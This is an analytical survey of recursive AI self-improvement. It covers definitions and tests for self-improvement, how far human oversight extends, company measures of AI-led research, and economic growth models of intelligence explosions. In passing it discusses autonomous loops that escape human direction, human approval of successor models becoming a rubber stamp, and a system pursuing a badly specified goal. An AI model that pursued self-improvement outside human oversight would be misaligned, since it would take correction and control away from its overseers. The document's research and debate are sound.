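The survey's main distinction is between *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and *open-ended recursive self-improvement*, which also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and has no fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, with people supervising the process. The classification is approximate because one person assigned the papers to categories and corrected those assignments, and it omits unpublished work at AI companies.

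The survey's distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement combines two properties that can occur separately. The system in *Hyperagents* falls between the two categories because it can edit the procedure that proposes its edits, which is part of the machinery of improvement, but is still evaluated with fixed tests.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, treat such properties separately. They describe a system by how long its changes last, which of its own parts it can modify (its "mutable scope", or *writable scope*), and how much of the loop it runs without outside intervention. They stress that these three properties need not increase together. They reserve the term *recursive development* for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates.

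Kinds of AI system vary considerably in how much of themselves they can change. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, compare several kinds by whether they can change their weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Self-play also produces new training data, and a model that learns to reward itself changes its objective too. In their classification, only full recursive self-improvement can change all five, and they regard it as still theoretical.

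Agents built around a fixed model also differ in what they can edit. Many can edit only text, such as prompts, skill files and memories. *MOSS* (2026) argues that such edits change what the model reasons about but not the decisions made by the surrounding code. An agent that can edit the code can do everything text edits allow and more.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a prompt or a memory rule as part of the updating mechanism if it governs future improvement, so a part's format does not settle whether it belongs to the improver. A note about a user's favourite font would be content, while a note on how to choose between two versions of a program would belong to the improver, even if both were in the same file.

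Niu and colleagues use a simpler criterion, whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. They treat AlphaEvolve as a precursor to recursive self-improvement because its rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating programs stay largely fixed. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* goes further, since each modified agent takes part in the next cycle, and *Hyperagents* goes further still.

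But a system can change how it produces improvements without getting better at producing them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore proposes two controlled comparisons for robots that learn from failed attempts:

1. The improver uses what it learned from earlier repairs to write procedures for handling new failures. These procedures must teach robots better than the procedures of its earlier version do, when the robots are otherwise equivalent.
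2. The improver then uses the same knowledge to revise itself. The revised version must outperform both the improver it replaced and another revision made from the same repair records with that knowledge frozen.

The second comparison matters because almost any sensible revision might help. If the two revisions do equally well, the knowledge the improver gained did not make the revision succeed. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* included a partial control of this kind, a run in which the original agent did all the editing.

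Passing both comparisons once could still be luck or a single easy gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires *positive recursive gain* over several generations. A successor shows this gain if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Suppose the first system needs 100 hours of computing to make an improvement, its successor needs 80 for a comparable one, and the third system needs 64. Both successors show positive recursive gain. If the third system also needed 80 hours, the gain would have stopped after one generation, even if the systems kept getting better at their ordinary tasks.

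### Four tests

These definitions reduce to four tests:

- **Depth:** a change reaches the improver and makes it better at generating or choosing later changes.
- **Retention:** the change lasts into later rounds.
- **Closure:** the system itself proposes, tests and adopts changes. This is a matter of degree.
- **Repetition:** each round's gains help to produce the next round's, over several rounds.

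| Definition | Depth | Retention | Closure | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement | Required | Implied | Not required | Not required |
| Yampolskiy's recursive self-improvement | Required | Implied | Required for the "direct" kind | Required, with growing gains |
| Chen and colleagues' open-ended kind | Required | Implied | Required in full | Not specified |
| Gong and colleagues' recursive development | A change to the update procedure is enough | Implied | A matter of degree | Not required |
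| Niu and colleagues' criterion | A change to how improvements arise is enough | Required | Required | The changed system must take part in the next cycle |
| *From Grind to Grasp* | Required | Implied | The earlier system must help | Required over several generations |

A process can pass any one of these tests and fail others. For example, *EvoAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a user profile, memories and skills from earlier conversations. These changes last, but the assistant's review prompts, extraction rules and update logic are fixed, so *EvoAgent* does not claim recursive self-improvement.

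A change can also have depth without retention. During a long task, an agent might find a much better way to test its ideas, use it for several hours, and then lose it when the session ends. If an engineer wrote that method into the agent's code instead, the change would have depth and retention but no closure.

In what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement, each gain helps with the next, but the process that makes the improvements stays the same. A self-optimising compiler does change the program that makes the improvements, but its gains soon end.

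Depth comes in degrees. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system with three levels. From the lowest up, an agent's scaffold carries out the task, an *evolver* rewrites the scaffold, and a *meta-evolver* rewrites the strategy the evolver uses to choose and test changes. The outermost logic and the language model used at all three levels stay frozen. A fourth level would add depth, but the same model would still produce the ideas.

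*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) is a good example of a limited claim. It uses a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues that runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process. Its robot-skill system reaches the first three levels, and the paper does not claim that it reaches the fifth. The developers also count a gain as self-improvement only if a comparison lineage provides a baseline for it.

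### Who or what improves itself

A cat does not improve itself by mutating, because most new mutations in its eggs or sperm can affect only its descendants, and the cat cannot choose the useful ones. Its lineage can improve, because a lineage includes the variation among many cats, the survival of some, and the genes that carry the results forward. Similarly, in the bacteria with the mutable stretch of DNA, individual cells switched form by chance, while lineages became better at switching.

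The same problem arises with software. Yampolskiy points out that a recursively improving program may replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, so it is unclear what the "self" is. He suggests that such a program is really building a different system to achieve the same goals better, and that the process could instead be called recursive *source-code* improvement. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, for a process that acts on itself, and say that "auto-improvement" would work equally well.

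*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* avoids the problem by treating lineages as the things that change. In its model, each program designs a descendant, and no program rewrites itself. The programs control variation and people control selection. A program's long-run success depends on how well its later descendants do, so a high-scoring program can still found a lineage that dies out.

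Language models fit this description better than they fit the idea of a program rewriting itself. A model that writes training code for its successor does not change its own weights, and the successor may have a different architecture and share none of those weights. The laboratory persists, with its staff, code, data, computers and procedures. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accordingly treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research and development system, which may include people.

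Sometimes even one laboratory is too small a unit. Burtsev compares the extra progress that a gain produces in later development cycles with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if the resulting *reproduction number* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Two rival laboratories that learn from each other can amplify their gains even if neither would do so alone. Suppose that a gain at either laboratory leads, in the next cycle, to a gain 0.7 times as large there and one 0.4 times as large at the other. In isolation, each laboratory's gain would shrink from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49. If both start with a gain of 1 and learn from each other, each has a gain of 1.1 in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after.

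If we widen the boundary too far, almost anything will pass the tests. Manufacturers use machine tools to make better ones, so the machine-tool industry improves part of its own machinery. Closure also becomes complete by definition once the boundary includes everyone who helps. To avoid this, we have to choose the boundary before applying the tests and keep it the same for all four.

AlphaEvolve shows how much the choice of boundary matters. If the system is AlphaEvolve alone, a faster kernel is a product and does not change how it searches. The same kernel could help to improve the system's ability to make further improvements if the system is Google with its Gemini models, because the next Gemini would take less computing time to train.

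### How much people may do

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows the loop to run through people and institutions, but requires that improvements in one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and that the process continue. More AI participation in research would not be enough. The paper reserves *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for a process in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with limited human direction. Such a process may still depend on human infrastructure, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify what people do and where.

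Other definitions are stricter. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) requires a self-evolving loop to run without human intervention. Yampolskiy counts teams of people and AI systems only as *indirect* recursive improvement. He does not count computer scientists using ever better software to write better AI as self-improvement, because the scientists themselves "remain unenhanced".

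The disagreement has practical consequences. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon realised that it needed a clearer definition of the term. Conitzer thinks recursive self-improvement already exists if the term covers AI that greatly speeds up development while people still do some of the steps. It is less clear what to call a process in which people only supply hardware or approve each step and AI does the rest.

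Human approval may also become a formality. Conitzer compares the person approving to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, researchers may find it even harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its successor is safe. A person would still have to approve the successor, but would contribute little to the decision. Counting human approvals can therefore make a loop look more open than it is.

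Burtsev uses closure in a different sense, defining *operational closure* as the fraction of a potential research gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system. If better AI could raise research productivity by 10%, but the laboratory can check and adopt only enough of its work to gain 6%, operational closure is 0.6. Efficient human reviewers could raise this figure, and a fully autonomous agent would lower it if its work failed evaluation. Operational closure can therefore be high even when people still do much of the work.

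Whether a self-improvement loop can run without people often depends on how its results are evaluated. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), more than two-thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed check their results against a target that a machine can verify. Across 22 subject areas, whether an area had a loop depended on whether a program could check the answers, not on how good models were at the subject. A more capable model would not by itself close the loop where only people can judge the work.

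### The case for keeping people in

Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta, propose that AI researchers aim for *co-improvement* rather than a fully closed loop. People and AI systems would do research together at every stage, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do it better, as they already do for programming.

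They argue that this would be faster, because AI cannot yet do the whole job, and people and AI are good at different parts of it. Past advances often needed new data and new methods together, and researchers spent a lot of effort on dead ends before finding the right combination. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the research and notice if the system was pursuing a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignored human needs.

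The argument about speed is most convincing while people still contribute something that AI systems lack. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and human participation could then become the slowest step. Their position paper does not test mixed teams against autonomous systems. The argument about safety depends on people understanding the work well enough to object, not on their being faster.

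Co-improvement would have less closure than autonomous self-improvement if only the AI counts as the system, but it could have more depth if the system also includes the researchers. Weston and Foerster want the collaboration to increase human knowledge and ability as well, which would answer Yampolskiy's objection that the scientists stay the same.

### How closed the loop is now

AI companies have published several measures of how much of their research AI does. Each covers a different part of the loop.

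In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared code base) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to write. If a researcher plans an experiment and Claude writes all the code for it, Claude's share is 100%, even though the researcher had the idea. Chen and colleagues note that the same essay describes choosing research directions as the remaining bottleneck.

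Anthropic published a measure closer to research in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect the result. The percentage also doesn't measure how important each piece of work was, so the 26% could include all of the most important decisions or none of them.

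In *Research Acceleration*, OpenAI announced the same month that by its own measurements it had reached the threshold of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The definition also leaves out turning a vague problem into a well-defined task, which is a large part of research.

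Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research from outside the companies in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, experts judged the quality of the finished research, which a count of merged code doesn't measure.

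Conitzer tried a much simpler experiment as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so without further instructions. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success. It did this work with almost no human help, but nothing in the process improved the system itself. The new model was also far less capable than the system that built it, partly because an ordinary user gets little computing power.

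These results all suggest that the loop is much more closed for carrying out research than for choosing or judging it. They give no direct evidence of depth or repetition. To show those, a company would have to demonstrate that improving one model made developing the next more productive, and that the next model led to a further gain in developing its successor. Burtsev points out that existing evaluations do not identify this causal effect.

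### Eight cases

The result of each test depends on the boundary, so the table states it for each case.

| Case and boundary | Depth | Retention | Closure | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising compiler: the program run on its own code | Partial: it works faster but finds no new methods | Yes | Partial: it makes the changes, but people wrote the methods | No: gains soon reach zero |
| Mutator allele: a bacterial lineage | Partial: more variation, but not always faster adaptation | Yes, though later mutations may reduce the effect | Yes | Rare: mutation rates usually fall again |
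| Origin of sex: a population | Yes: selection can combine good mutations | Yes | Yes | No: it was a rare event |
| Literacy: a society | Yes, if learned methods belong to the improver | Yes, while people keep teaching it | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Germline editing: a society with its geneticists | Possible, but nobody has shown it | Yes, in the edited person's descendants | Yes | Not so far |
| AlphaZero: the network and its training program | Partial: better play produces better training games | Yes | High: people wrote the rules of learning | Yes, within one game |
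| *Darwin Gödel Machine*: the agents and their archive | Partial: agents edit their own editing tools, but not the model | Yes | High: people chose the tasks and the selection rule | Partial: many rounds, without growing gains per edit |
| A laboratory with its models: staff, models, code and computers | Yes | Yes | High with staff inside, partial for the models alone | Plausible, but unmeasured |

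AlphaZero's rating for depth is the most debatable. It has some depth by Niu and colleagues' criterion, because each retained change to the network altered the games that produced the next improvement. A rating of "partial" seems right because the network improved the examples it learned from but not the learning method.

A mutator allele changes how much variation arises, but whether this improves the improver depends on how well adapted the population already is. Sex is a stronger candidate for depth, because it helps selection make better use of the mutations that arise. Sex may fail the repetition test, partly because recombination also makes some later changes to the improver harder to select.

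The disagreement over literacy is the one between Yudkowsky and Baum. The cell should read "No" if the improver is only the brain's inherited rules for learning. But if the system is a whole society, the improver includes researchers' methods, many of which depend on writing and help people develop further methods. Having to teach each child to read affects how the society retains the change, not how deep the change is.

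Germline editing can change inherited DNA, which literacy cannot, but He Jiankui's attempt to produce HIV resistance did not make anyone better at editing genes or discovering anything else. A change to a deep part of the system therefore does not necessarily count as deep under this test.

The laboratory passes the depth test more clearly than its models do, since its staff can replace the training algorithm, the evaluators and the models themselves. But it could do all this before it had any useful AI, and so can laboratories in other fields. What has changed is that the laboratory's own models now do some of the work. If the boundary includes staff, this hardly changes the closure rating, because people and models together were already running the loop. If it includes only the models, closure has risen quickly, but people still choose most of the problems and decide which successor to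 train.

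## Whether strong self-improvement has to be fast

A process can be strongly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense and still improve slowly. People often expect it to be fast for a reason the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965: a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, but that depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

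### The same curve from two kinds of process

In the weak case, an improver of constant ability adds to a content base C. The constant k includes the improver's ability, and the exponent p measures how much existing content helps to produce more:

dC/dt = kCᵖ

In the strong case, the improver's ability I affects its own growth:

dI/dt = kIʳ

If the exponent is 1, doubling the quantity doubles the rate at which it increases, which gives exponential growth. The rate less than doubles if the exponent is below 1 and more than doubles if it is above 1. In the latter case, the quantity in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. The table gives the values for k = 0.1 and a starting value of 1.

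| Exponent | Time 10 | Time 15 | Time 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the value grows past any finite limit before time 20. The two equations differ only in the letters used for their variables, so a weak process and a strong one with the same exponent follow the same curve. A weak process with an exponent of 1.5 far outgrows a strong one with an exponent of 0.5.

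*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) discusses the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over about a million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. This corresponds to an exponent of 2. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but most of the increase came after people had modern brains, which suggests that culture can have strongly rising returns without any change to the brain. The trend also broke long before reaching infinity. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

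Structure does make a difference if everything else is equal. Suppose that existing content contributes an exponent p, and that the improver's ability is proportional to Cᵃ instead of staying constant. The total exponent is then p + a. If p is 0.5 and a is 1, the total rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and slow growth becomes explosive. But if each discovery makes the next one harder, p may be negative. With p at −0.5 and a still at 1, the total is only 0.5.

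### Ladders and dominoes

Yudkowsky expected strong processes to behave differently because their improvements can set off further improvements. In 2002 he compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the AI can find new ways to improve itself at each rung and keeps climbing if these are enough to reach the next one. He also compared it to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping the first one depends mostly on how the others are arranged.

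Suppose that each improvement leads on average to R further improvements of the same size. One improvement by the programmers then produces a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This comes to 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit. R has much the same role as the reproduction number in Burtsev's model. A small increase in R can greatly increase the total when R is close to 1, so the eventual effect of a single improvement is hard to predict from its size.

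The comparison does not establish what R is. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that he had no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay, or how fast progress would be after it. He argued that AI was unlikely to stop at the human level, because humans were simply the first hominids intelligent enough to study their own evolution. That is a good reason to doubt there is a barrier at the human level, but an AI could still pass that level slowly.

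In 2008 he went further and predicted that recursive self-improvement should either level off or explode. For progress to stay steady, returns would have to fall at just the right rate to cancel the gains in ability. The model partly supports this, since growth is exponential only if the exponent is exactly 1.

With an exponent of 0.5, ability never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. It reaches 36 at time 100 and 121 at time 200. Ord also points out that a power of I is only one form the feedback could take. If the rate of growth equals I ln I, ability that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability never becomes infinite. The strength of the feedback can also change, so a process may speed up for a while and then slow down.

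### What past accelerations show

Robin Hanson compared Yudkowsky's theory with history. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a reply from their 2008 debate, he read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth:

1. A new dominant process of improvement, such as natural selection, brains with culture, or an AI that can redesign itself.
2. A change to the protected workings of such a process, such as cells, sex, writing or science.
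3. An object-level innovation that makes others possible.

If this is right, the largest accelerations in history should have come with natural selection and human culture. Hanson listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two belonged to the second level and none to the first. He granted that the fossil record is poor. A commenter replied that humans are very noticeable in it, since the large mammals of North America disappeared around the time people arrived.

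Hanson thought the more recent evidence was better. By his estimates from that period, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry began. Farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry multiplied it by another 60. He judged that the arrival of humans had produced a jump of similar size, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implied that it should have been much larger.

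He also disagreed about the causes. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. People probably took up farming once they had learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. He guessed that networks of specialists mattered more for industry than scientific thinking, which had appeared many times before without much effect. Farming began thousands of years before writing, which supports his view that writing didn't cause it.

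Yudkowsky replied that this kind of evidence relies on surface similarities between events with different causes. Like his 2002 argument against extrapolating from history, this is a fair objection to treating Hanson's figures as a forecast for AI, and the figures cover only three transitions. But they count against the idea that a process has to change its deepest level to speed up a great deal.

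The two men disagreed less about speed than they seemed to. Hanson also expected fast change, since another jump of 60 to 250 times in the growth rate would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. He accepted that deeper innovations are probably more powerful, other things being equal. His main point about AI was that being able to change one's own workings doesn't bring the wisdom to change them well, and Eurisko is a good example.

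### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that research productivity had fallen sharply in industries from farming to computer chips. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

A model by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord and others apply to AI, describes this pattern. If A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour,

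dA/dt = δ Lᵏ A¹⁻ᵝ

Here δ is a constant. The exponent κ (the raised k above) is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. In that case, with a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate of A falls.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 − β + κ, which is above 1 if κ is greater than β. With κ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and the growth rate rises over time. With the same κ and β = 0.8, the exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the growth rate still falls.

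The ratio κ/β, called the *return to research*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Its break-even value is 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

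These estimates come from a period when people did the research, and nobody knows whether the same relationship would hold for millions of AI researchers. The supply of computers was also growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have required more experiments. On the other hand, Ord points out that such models count only how many AI researchers the computers can run, and leave out the possibility that the researchers also become more intelligent.

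Software is only one source of feedback. Better AI can also help to design chips, and the money it earns can pay for more computers and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a method for combining such loops, developed by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), to derive a condition for accelerating growth in which the strengths of the loops add up. If software alone contributes 0.6 and the loops through revenue contribute another 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, though neither kind of loop could sustain it alone. The loops through revenue are slower, because companies need time to sell products and build data centres.

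### One slow part

The arithmetic that limited Engelbart's tools applies to AI research too. If AI does 80% of the work in a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. The other 20% of the work then takes up 71% of the time. If AI becomes ten times faster again at the same tasks, the project still takes 20.8 days, and no further speedup on those tasks can bring it below 20.

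This limit changes if AI learns to do more of the work. If AI did 95% of the work at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast. The work keeps accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the tasks that slow it down. Davidson and colleagues found that a feedback loop can overcome hard-to-automate tasks in theory if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues say there is little evidence about which tasks will stay hard to automate.

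Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects these losses to accumulate. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. A researcher who uses three or four AI agents gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Agents built on similar models also tend to produce similar ideas, so adding more leads to repetition.

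Lambert also objects that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a model's error on a fixed test, but that doesn't necessarily make the model more useful. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He also expects people to keep deciding which of a company's projects get expensive computing time.

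Lambert bases this on his experience training models, not on measurements. The limit on how many tasks a person can assign would matter less if AI systems could assign them well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is evidence that AI is improving at one of the slower parts of research, although Anthropic was testing its own model.

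A shortage of computers for experiments could be harder to overcome. Its effect depends on how far researchers can make up for it, for example by working out in advance which experiments would fail. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, more or better researchers can keep research growing without more computers. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve little unless the number of computers grows too.

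*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which software research alone could cause an explosion. In its notation, φ measures how past progress affects new progress, λ measures the returns to extra research effort, and γ is the weight of computing power in research. The last column uses made-up values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5.

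| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8, so no explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so an explosion |

The condition in the first row is very demanding, because if a field met it, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Small experiments also may not keep predicting what works in the largest training runs. If experiments have to grow with those runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

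Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, capability can't exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

Some parts of AI development also have little room for improvement. If a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect *growth spurts*, in which AI rapidly improves the parts it is good at until the other parts limit overall progress. Such a spurt could also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at optimising code while its other abilities and the economy improve at their usual pace.

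### How short each cycle can become

Ord draws attention to the *generation time*, the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. If every cycle takes three months, there are only eight cycles in two years. The gains may get larger each time, but a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the cycles would have to keep getting shorter. If the first took 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, an unlimited number of cycles would fit into 24 months.

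Real improvement cycles always take some time. The longest training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to train with less computing power, but nobody knows how much these methods can shorten it. Growth can still be fast if cycles have a minimum length. If each three-month cycle made a system ten times as capable, eight cycles, or two years, would make it 100 million times as capable.

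In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether rapid growth could last. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, and that computers face physical limits. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources that produce it. In computer chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in playing strength.

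The chess example depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating can represent an exponential rise in those odds. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so they can't simply read its exponent off a graph.

Thorstad's other objections apply on any scale. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption, and that growth in natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. But they do not know where AI research would level off. If it levelled off at many thousands of times today's level, growth could be explosive for a short time and still change a great deal. Thorstad's objections are therefore more convincing against endless growth than against a large, brief acceleration.

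### Whether AI progress sustains itself yet

Fast progress in AI does not by itself show that AI is causing it. Burtsev points out that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a system can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power for AI grows about 11-fold a year, a figure that combines 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware investment with gains in chips and algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of this growth comes from investment and better chips.

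Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They then follow a small gain around the loop:

1. A 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.
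2. If each point makes research 15% more productive, this raises research effort by about 1%.
3. With a return to research of 1, a 1% rise in effort is just enough to sustain the next 1% gain in efficiency.

So progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by more than about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

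The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and speeding up engineering tasks does not speed up all of research by the same amount. A twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return to research of 1, but Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate of 1.9 would lower the threshold to about 8%. The fourfold figure would then be just high enough, while the twofold figure would still fall well short.

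The effect of each point also seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months. This measures use, not results, but a company probably would not increase use so much without seeing some benefit. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

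Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This does not rule out a smaller effect. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that even if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, the growth rate of effective computing power would rise by only about 45%.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, co-wrote the economists' paper. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast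 by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more of their data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much of a laboratory's research budget is spent on running AI researchers. They need those figures to estimate how much a better model adds to research. They also suggest a randomised trial in which research teams are given models of different ability, to measure how much more the teams with better models achieve.
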